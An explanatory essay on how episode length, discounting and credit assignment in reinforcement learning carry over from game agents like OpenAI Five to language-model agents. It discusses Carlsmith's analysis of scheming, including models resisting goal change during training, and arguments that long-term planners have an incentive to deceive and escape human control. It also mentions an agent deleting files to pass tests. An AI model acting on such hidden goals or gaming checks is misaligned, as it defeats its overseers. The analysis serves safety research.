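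The main argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training never directly encourages them and penalizes them whenever they lower the score within the episode. Suppose the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century. It scores nothing, and training makes such letters less likely. Designers can also test for such goals by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith considers this promising, but only until the model understands how its training works. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its goal.

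Training might also produce a long-term goal because the goal improves performance. A model that understands its training and wants something in the distant future may try hard to score well now, so that it survives with its goal intact. Carlsmith cites Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, for a version in which training turns a model's short-term goals into longer-term ones.

One objection, which Carlsmith discussed with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that training changes a network only in tiny steps that each help immediately. Making a model's curiosity last slightly longer would probably not turn it into a schemer, so the first step would bring no benefit. Carlsmith compares this to expecting a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family to start working for the distant future after a tiny change to his brain. But he doesn't consider the objection decisive. Following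 a suggestion by the researcher Richard Ngo, he notes that people have poor intuitions about which paths exist among millions of parameters, much as some once thought that eyes could not evolve in small steps.

Evidence from game agents can't settle this dispute. Their inputs describe a match but don't indicate that they are in training, that someone may modify them or that other matches will follow. AlphaStar would have needed that knowledge to scheme, and Carlsmith adds that it would also have needed to be much more goal-directed than winning at StarCraft required.

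### Do longer episodes make such goals more likely?

Carlsmith thinks training on longer tasks makes a model at least somewhat more likely to develop goals that reach past the end of the task. A model trained on month-long tasks gets more practice at predicting and reasoning about distant consequences. If scheming requires many such habits and not just a new goal, a model that already has them needs fewer changes to become a schemer. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about the next year will more likely extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He can't justify this intuition, and he doubts that a five-minute limit is simpler to learn than a one-month limit.

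He also argues, on the other side, that the main reason not to expect beyond-episode goals applies to episodes of any length. A year-long episode puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years than a five-minute episode does. In both cases, training penalizes a model for giving up reward within the episode to gain something after it ends.

The probe results from Dota 2 and Sokoban are slightly relevant to the claim about habits. They suggest that a longer horizon doesn't reliably produce more reasoning about the future, and that a predictable task can produce such reasoning without a longer horizon. But these results don't concern goals, and nobody has compared how agents trained at different horizons act when they can trade reward in one episode for reward in another.

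Developers could also instil long-term goals more directly, by deliberately training for them. A company that wants an AI system to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward, so it may reward actions that an evaluator judges likely to raise profit. The system might learn to please the evaluator, or it might learn to care about profit made long after the episode ends. Carlsmith worries that such judgements are too coarse to distinguish the intended long-term goal from similar ones. For example, an evaluator may see that a plan will probably make money in three years but miss the harm it will do in the meantime.

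He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than human, understands its training and learned from varied long-horizon tasks by standard methods. He suggests that training on shorter tasks could lower the risk. The figure is his personal judgement about a type of system very different from AlphaStar.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), that long-term planning agents generally have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal this incentive. CHAI, the lead author's research centre, explains in its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), that testing is difficult because a test of whether a system would escape human control may give it the opportunity to do so. Cohen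 and colleagues therefore propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

By this argument, episode length can matter for safety even if an agent's goals end with the episode. An agent that cares only about its reward this month has a reason to take over whatever produces the reward, if it can do so within the month. Carlsmith agrees, and says that misaligned systems trained on longer episodes will look increasingly like schemers even if they aren't.

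Whether the incentive has any effect depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI Five could move, attack, cast spells and use items, and none of these actions gave it access to the computers that calculated its reward. Its 14-minute horizon was therefore harmless in this respect, and a horizon of several hours probably would have been too.

*Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Regulators can observe actions more easily than goals or planning horizons. But sequence length alone would be a poor measure of danger, since OpenAI Five takes about 20,000 actions per game without human approval.

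### When selection reaches across episodes

In the training described so far, each update depends only on rewards within an episode, so the end of the episode limits what the agent learns to pursue. A second layer of training can remove that limit without changing the reward or the discount factor. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this with a very small game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020).

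The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the round before.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set γ to 0, so the learning algorithm counted only the current round's reward and each round was effectively its own episode. An agent that responds only to rewards within the episode should defect.

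Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always learned to defect. Carlsmith uses this result to argue against the assumption that training automatically favours whatever earns the most reward over the whole run. The algorithm reinforces whichever of the two moves earns more in the current round, and it doesn't reinforce earlier moves for leading to a good round.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their parameters. Many of the agents then cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gains half a point once, then loses half a point in every later round. Steady cooperators soon outperform it, and copies of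 them can replace it.

Selection over several rounds explains part of this result, but cooperation also appeared when replacement took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to be in the rounds with higher rewards. They found the same kind of effect without a population in Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action. With γ still at 0 and a specially chosen starting point, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time. From an ordinary starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

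To reduce cooperation, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the game after each round, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen with ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in some runs with only ten learners. The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the recommendation system more accurate but also changed its users' interests faster.

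The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter, which set their probability of defecting, so it would be odd to say they had goals. But the experiment shows that training can favour effects beyond the apparent episode. In Carlsmith's terms, the selection step made the incentivized episode longer than the intuitive one.

He also describes how this could happen in StarCraft. Suppose 1,000 agents each play 100 games, learning as they go, and the designers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This selection would favour an agent that sacrificed earlier games to play the last one better, for instance by using them to practise.

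AlphaStar's league did not select agents in this way. Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent learned from its own matches, and that they reset exploiters to the parameters learned from human games instead of copying a winner. Krueger and colleagues didn't test the league, so their result isn't evidence that AlphaStar learned to sacrifice one match for another. DeepMind did use population-based training for its earlier agents that played Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, so those agents would be a better place to look for this behavior.

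Matches in AlphaStar's league were not completely independent. AlphaStar met opponents more often if it tended to lose to them, and never met some that it always beat. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. Beating an old version made that version less likely to be chosen again, while losing to it left its chances unchanged. An agent with the goal of winning as many games as possible over the whole of training could therefore have lost to weak opponents now and then to keep meeting them. OpenAI Five seems not to have done this on any large scale, since the old versions' chances of being chosen fell as it improved. This is what one would expect from an agent trained to win each game separately.

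Ordinary results in the league could also easily be mistaken for signs of a long-term goal. The main exploiters' performance fell during training, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the main agents becoming harder to exploit. An exploiter with the goal of avoiding a reset would also have had a reason to win less often, because the league reset a main exploiter once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it reached a time limit. But the exploiters had no information about resets, and every match rewarded them for winning.

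## What carries over to language-model agents, and what does not?

Researchers, including OpenAI's own, had mostly believed that long time horizons would require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. In June 2018, when OpenAI Five had just started beating amateur teams, OpenAI wrote that the Dota 2 results suggested "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least when they run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring.

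The claim that agents can learn long tasks without hierarchical methods has held up well. Language-model agents now work through tasks with hundreds of steps, and they are usually trained with PPO, which was also used for OpenAI Five, or with simplified relatives of it. Some researchers use hierarchical methods, but the standard training methods work without them.

The condition about exploration has turned out to be the hardest to meet. OpenAI Five started from random play and relied on shaped rewards to guide its exploration. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a large amount of text, so it can already write a plausible proof or program, and some of its first attempts succeed. Its training is therefore closer to that of AlphaStar, which imitated human players before it learned from wins and losses.

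### One reward for a whole attempt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and researchers usually treat each token the model writes as one action. In each turn, a language-model agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as a web search, and its environment returns the result. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent takes a series of these turns and then gives a final answer. The agent receives a reward only after that answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't.

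Language-model training often uses a discount factor of 1, which *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls common practice. A discount would cause trouble because its effect depends on what counts as a step. In a coding test in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attempt can last 300 turns and fill 128,000 tokens. With OpenAI Five's final horizon of 6,300 steps, the final reward would have a weight of less than two billionths at the start of such an attempt if every token counted as a step, and 95% if every turn did. These tasks are therefore longer than a game of Dota 2 when measured in tokens but shorter when measured in turns, and with γ = 1 designers don't have to choose a unit. As with AlphaStar, a single reward of limited size also keeps the variance of the return low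 without a discount.

Many developers have made a bigger change and dropped the value function. The most common method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the results. The advantage of attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

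If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

GRPO applies an attempt's final result equally to every token, so even the first token gets the full result without a chain of forecasts in between. But this doesn't distinguish the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. *ProCAP* (2026) points out that GRPO rewards a harmful turn in a successful attempt and penalises a useful turn in a failed one. When all attempts in a group end alike, the results also provide no training signal. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight.

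Developers accept these drawbacks because a critic for a large language model is hard to train well and, as Hou and colleagues note, roughly doubles the memory needed for the parameters.

### Bringing the critic back

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance investigated why critics had failed. When they used ordinary PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on long mathematical solutions, its answers became shorter soon after training began. The model ended up solving 5.6% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition.

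They found two causes. One is that developers usually start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. This network gives unfinished answers low scores, so the critic's forecast rises as an answer grows, whatever the answer contains. Training treats each rise as a result better than expected and credits the tokens that came before it. Early tokens got the most credit, so training favoured them over later tokens and the answers got shorter.

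The second cause was λ, which sets how far ahead the critic's training targets rely on observed rewards rather than on its own predictions. At the usual value of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token written 100 tokens before the end. In a solution thousands of tokens long, the critic was therefore learning almost entirely from its own inaccurate predictions.

VC-PPO addresses this with two changes. First, the critic trains on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions match the results. Then, during the main training, the critic uses λ = 1 so that it always learns from the real result, while the policy keeps a smaller λ to reduce noise. In a test limited to about 8,000 tokens, the first change alone raised the AIME score to 29.4% and both together raised it to 41.9%, while GRPO scored 35.8%.

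OpenAI Five learned very well with λ = 0.95 throughout, but the same setting failed here. One likely reason is that OpenAI Five's shaped rewards corrected its critic every few seconds, whereas a language model's critic gets a single reward at the end. The starting point also matters, because a bad critic can do little harm to an agent that plays at random but can quickly ruin a model that already reasons well. Yuan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiments.

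A month later Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl).

The span of λ is then αl tokens, a fixed share of the answer's length l. Here α is set to 0.05, so the span is 5% of the answer's length. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and Hou and colleagues use the same formula with α = 1.5, which makes the span 30 times as long for an answer of the same length.

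| Agent or method | Span of λ as a share of the episode | Weight of the final reward for the first action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| *VAPO* | 5% | 0.000000002 |
| Hou and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | 150% | 0.51 |

In OpenAI Five, nearly all the credit for distant events came from the critic. In the newest of these methods, about half the credit comes from the actual result, even for the first token, and the critic mainly adjusts for the task's difficulty and how well the attempt was going.

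The reported gains over methods without a critic vary a good deal.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Test | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 48.8 |
| *VAPO* | 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| Hou and colleagues | 30 billion | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 27.0 | 29.8 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Average of five mathematics tests | 42.7 | 43.3 |
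| Shen and colleagues | 35 billion | Average of seven tests | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | 397 billion | Average of five tests | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Each method's developers ran these comparisons, and the methods include other improvements besides the critic. Removing the critic's initial training from VAPO cut its score from 60 to 11, so a badly prepared critic is much worse than none. The benefit also doesn't extend to every subject, since VC-PPO scored 48.8 on a test of graduate-level science questions and GRPO scored 49.4.

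Researchers disagree somewhat about whether ordinary critics can keep improving. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and repeating the training with a different random seed changed the results a lot. They argue that a single pass through a network may not be enough computation to judge a half-finished solution. Their own critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, did better. But Shen and colleagues obtained clear gains with ordinary critics for much larger models, after training the critics on attempts by policies of different strengths. The ordinary critics in Shan and Zhong's study may have been trained on too few long, correct solutions.

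Training language-model agents also raises the question of whether to assign credit to turns or to tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a critic's forecasts stay fairly steady while the agent writes a turn and change mostly between turns, after the environment responds, which suggests assigning credit by turn. But Hou and colleagues found that using a single value for each turn gave worse results than using a value for each token. The multiscale method assigns credit to each turn and then divides it among the turn's tokens, which seems a sensible compromise.

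### Longer tasks instead of longer horizons

OpenAI Five's designers raised its discount horizon in stages. Designers of language-model agents can't do that because they fix γ at 1, but many lengthen the task in stages instead.

DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model by Luo, Tan and colleagues, is an early example of raising the token limit during training. According to its model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the limit was 8,000 tokens for the first 1,040 training steps, 16,000 until step 1,520 and 24,000 after that. The same developers' card for a later model, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, reports AIME scores of 33%, 38% and 43% after the three stages. The main purpose was to save money, since short attempts take less compute and the first stage needed only 8 graphics processors instead of 32. The original model solved 28.8% of the problems when it had enough tokens, but only 22.9% at the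 beginning of the first stage, presumably because the limit cut off some of its longer answers.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) applies the idea to the number of turns an agent may take. In an information-search task, agents allowed 10 turns from the start improved quickly and then collapsed. Agents allowed 5 turns learned steadily but reached a ceiling. Agents whose limit rose in phases did best. The paper attributes the collapse to noisy returns, poor credit assignment and habits that had earned rewards by accident. This is better evidence that a gradual increase helps than OpenAI's results, because OpenAI made no such comparison for its own schedule.

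Schedules like these can only go up, and the designers have to guess where to stop. The controller that Zhang and colleagues built sets the limit from the agent's recent successes. It finds the number of turns within which 90% of them finished, adds a margin of a few turns, and moves the limit part of the way toward that total. Suppose the limit is 50 turns, 90% of successes took at most 22, and the margin is 5. The target is 27, and if the limit moves a tenth of the way at each update, it falls to 47.7. Starting from a limit of either 10 or 50, the controller settled in the range where further turns had stopped helping, and it reduced tokens per training step by up to 25%. One weakness of this design is that a task that needs far more turns than the limit allows never produces a success, so it can't raise the limit.

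These schedules resemble OpenAI Five's in starting with a problem that gives clear feedback. But they change the episode itself, while OpenAI Five's schedule changed only the weights on rewards within it. OpenAI Five played full games from its first day, so even with a horizon of 60 seconds, the end of a game affected what it learned about the last few minutes. A language model with a limit of 8,000 tokens gets no experience of what comes after that limit.

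The two kinds of limit also differ in how unfinished work is handled. When a training segment ended partway through a Dota 2 game, OpenAI Five's critic estimated the reward still to come. Zhang and colleagues count an unfinished attempt as a failure, which teaches the agent to hurry. DeepCoder's developers leave unfinished attempts out of the training signal so that the model isn't penalised for thinking at length. They report that the model can use 64,000 tokens after being trained with a limit of 32,000. With γ = 1, a late success is worth as much as an early one, so a penalty for unfinished attempts may be the only thing in training that discourages an agent from wasting time.

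### A game of Dota 2 and a week in business

Almost all of these experiments use tasks that a computer can check within minutes or hours. Companies also want agents that do well at work whose results take longer to appear. For example, an agent might run an online shop for a week, setting prices, buying advertisements and answering customers, with the profit as its reward.

| | A game of Dota 2 | A week of running a shop |
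|---|---|---|
| Attempts in ten months | About 500 million | About 43,000, with 1,000 shops at once |
| Cost of one attempt | A fraction of a second of a modern chip's time for training, plus running the game | A week of model use, plus whatever money the agent spends or loses |
| Rewards on the way | Gold, experience and towers, often within seconds | Sales within hours; returned goods and lost customers much later |
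| Reset afterwards | Complete | Customers, stock and reputation carry over |
| Simulation | The game program is the real environment | Only an approximation of customers and competitors |

The first figure comes from OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play, which at 45 minutes a game is about 500 million games. Berner and colleagues put the computing power for the whole run at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 10¹⁴ operations per game. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Running a shop for 500 million weeks would take about ten million years.

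A pretrained model needs far fewer attempts. DeepScaleR's first two stages used about two million, based on the batch sizes in its model card. But 1,000 shops, each supplying one attempt a week, would still produce only about 43,000 in ten months, or 2% of that. If each attempt put $1,000 at risk, the total would be $43 million, and the model would lose much of it to beginner's mistakes.

The missing reset is a more basic problem. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but nobody can rerun a shop's week from the same starting point. Using several similar shops instead would work poorly, because differences in profit would come partly from the shops themselves. Hou and colleagues note that learning from real use usually provides only one attempt per task, so they train on single attempts and use a critic to estimate the expected result. To test this, they rewarded a model for writing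 in one style and then changed the preferred style twice. The critic adapted to each change faster than a running average of recent rewards did. Shen and colleagues found that a critic helped most with single attempts. With a critic, their 35-billion-parameter model reached an average of 80.9, while two methods without one peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined.

Resetting an environment takes work even on a computer. *AgentGym-RL* had to add a function that restores each test website to its original state after every episode, because changes left by earlier attempts would otherwise pile up. The paper also found that reinforcement learning helped most in simulated worlds with clear rules. Its agent's score on a set of simulated science experiments rose from 1.5 to 50.5, but the gains on realistic websites and in searching for information were moderate.

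Rewards along the way would make the shop easier to learn, as they did in Dota 2. An agent rewarded for sales gets feedback within hours, but it can also earn that reward by selling at a loss. The company would therefore face the same trade-off as OpenAI's designers, with far fewer chances to find out whether its choice of rewards worked.

Software engineering is much more like Dota 2 than like running a shop, because a developer can copy a program, let an agent change it, run the tests and discard the copy. Progress on long coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of how quickly agents trained with the same methods will learn to run a business, though skills learned in one may help in the other.

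### Results that arrive after the data

A week's profit may itself be a poor measure. The company may care whether customers are still buying after six months, but it stops recording each attempt at the end of the week. OpenAI Five did not solve this problem, because although it trained on half-minute segments that ended before the result was known, the game continued and a later segment supplied the result within a couple of hours.

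Bootstrapping can't show whether a critic's forecasts are right unless the result is eventually observed. If γ = 1 and no reward arrives during the week, the TD error is just the change in the forecast, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). A critic that predicts a 90% chance of success in every situation therefore has a TD error of zero throughout the week, and so does one that always predicts 10%.

The company would have to track the results of at least some weeks for the full six months and train the critic on them. By then the results would describe an old version of the agent. How much this matters depends on the task, but experiments with language models suggest critics need to keep up with the policy. Hou and colleagues normally update the critic twice for every policy update, and when they updated it only once, the score on one mathematics test fell from 74.8 to 69.8. Shan and colleagues found that even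 GPT-5 was poor at predicting whether another model would solve a problem unless it had enough information about that model. A six-month delay would be far worse than either of these problems, and the market might also have changed.

Current methods mostly avoid the issue. The critics in VC-PPO, VAPO and the work of Hou, Shen and their colleagues all learn from the actual result, with λ = 1, so they must wait until the attempt is over. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method most similar to OpenAI Five's segments, for coding tasks too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, the agent writes a summary, then continues from the summary and its last few turns. This divides the attempt into segments, but the final result still determines the reward for all of them.

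If each segment received that reward as though the task had ended there, early actions would get too much credit. Li and colleagues therefore multiply a segment's advantages by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the agent wrote in later segments. For example, with γ = 1, a λ span of 30,000 tokens and N = 40,000, the factor is about 0.26. They call this method an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to pass forecasts from each segment to the one before it, which would slow training.

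With a critic trained on six-month results, an agent could learn from week-long tasks to act for effects months away, which would matter for safety as well as skill.

### Why Dota skills stayed in Dota

OpenAI's 2018 post said the company would ultimately judge the Dota 2 system by its use in real-world tasks, but the trained agent could only play Dota 2.

In his essay *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the prior knowledge that an agent brings to the task. Researchers long concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI then put great effort into environments, hoping that an agent that had mastered enough of them could also use a computer. Its agents solved Dota 2, but the skill didn't transfer to other domains. In Yao's view, the missing part was prior knowledge, which came from training on text rather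 than from reinforcement learning. A person can reason about a new game using what they know of the world, and a language model can do something similar.

AlphaStar's dependence on human data fits this explanation, but the format of inputs and outputs is also part of the reason. OpenAI Five took in about 16,000 numbers describing a Dota 2 match and put out Dota 2 commands, so nobody could have described another task to it. Language models use text for nearly every task, so a skill learned on one task at least has a chance to transfer to another.

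Prior knowledge hasn't made language models good at every game. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 100 newly built versions of popular casual games. People and models each had two minutes of game time, and the game paused every second so that a model could choose an action. The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score, averaged over the games. On 30 to 40% of the games, the models scored under 1% of the human score. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

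These models are about a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. The pattern still shows that length is only one of the things that make a task hard, because two minutes is very short. After 45,000 years of practice, OpenAI Five could play 45-minute matches of one game well. The 2025 models had some idea of how to play most games but had trouble learning a new one on the spot.

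The same caution applies to the best-known measure of task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR timed people on a range of mostly software tasks and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would be nearly seven hours by December 2026. But these lengths are how long the tasks take people. A model may finish a seven-hour task in a fraction of that time, and it need not have trained on episodes of that length. It would therefore be a mistake to read a seven-hour "time horizon" as thirty times OpenAI Five's 14-minute discount horizon.

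### What the game agents had no chance to want

For goals, three features of language-model agents matter more than the length of their training tasks.

Unlike the game agents, a language model knows about the world outside its task, because it has read about companies, computers, machine learning and people who work for decades towards a goal. It can represent a future beyond the current task even before reinforcement learning begins. It may also understand that it is in training, which Carlsmith counts among the requirements for scheming.

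Language-model agents can also carry information forward in writing, whereas OpenAI Five's memory lasted for only one game. Li and colleagues train their agent to write summaries that help it finish the task. Better summaries raised the success rate from 49.0% to 55.5% when the same agent did the work and only the model writing the summaries changed. So far, summaries are rewarded only for their effect on the current task. If a developer let an agent keep its notes from one task to the next and rewarded it for all the tasks together, the whole series would in effect be one episode, and training would favour notes and other actions that helped in later tasks.

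There are good commercial reasons to give language-model agents a long-term memory. Yao complains that tests of AI agents treat each task separately, whereas a human engineer gets better at working on a program as she becomes familiar with it. An agent that could do the same would be more useful to employers. Unlike the game agents, it would also have real opportunities to accept a worse result in one episode for a better result in another.

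The last difference is that actions outside a simulation have lasting effects. A deployed agent can send an email, spend money or change a program that thousands of people use. Training environments usually reset after each attempt, so an agent trained in them has had no practice in exploiting lasting effects or avoiding them. The lack of practice in avoiding them may cause trouble sooner. An agent that deletes files to make a test pass loses nothing in training if the files are restored for the next attempt. It could do the same after deployment, where the files stay deleted, even without a long-term goal.

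One can conclude that the danger is greater than the game cases suggest. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five lacked both the knowledge to form goals beyond the current match and the means to act on them, whereas a language-model agent has both. On this reading, the harmlessness of OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon gives no reassurance about an agent trained on week-long tasks in a company's computer system.

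The games may instead lead us to overestimate how much reinforcement learning shapes what an agent pursues. All of OpenAI Five's behavior came from a few hand-written rules and from rewards over about 500 million games. DeepScaleR's training used two million attempts to adjust a model that already had most of its abilities. Its developers rewarded it for correct answers to separate problems, and even with γ = 1, nothing after an answer counted. A language model also takes its task from written instructions, which can include when to stop. If it has goals that last beyond the task, they may come from the text it learned from or from deliberate training of its character. If so, shortening the tasks would do little to remove them.

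The first reading is stronger on whether the games should reassure anyone, because developers are now removing the features that made the game agents safe in this respect. The second gives a fair reason not to blame the horizon. An experiment could separate the two readings better than argument can. Researchers could train copies of one language model on tasks of different lengths, with the same total amount of training, and then use Carlsmith's test to see whether each copy accepts less reward now for more later.
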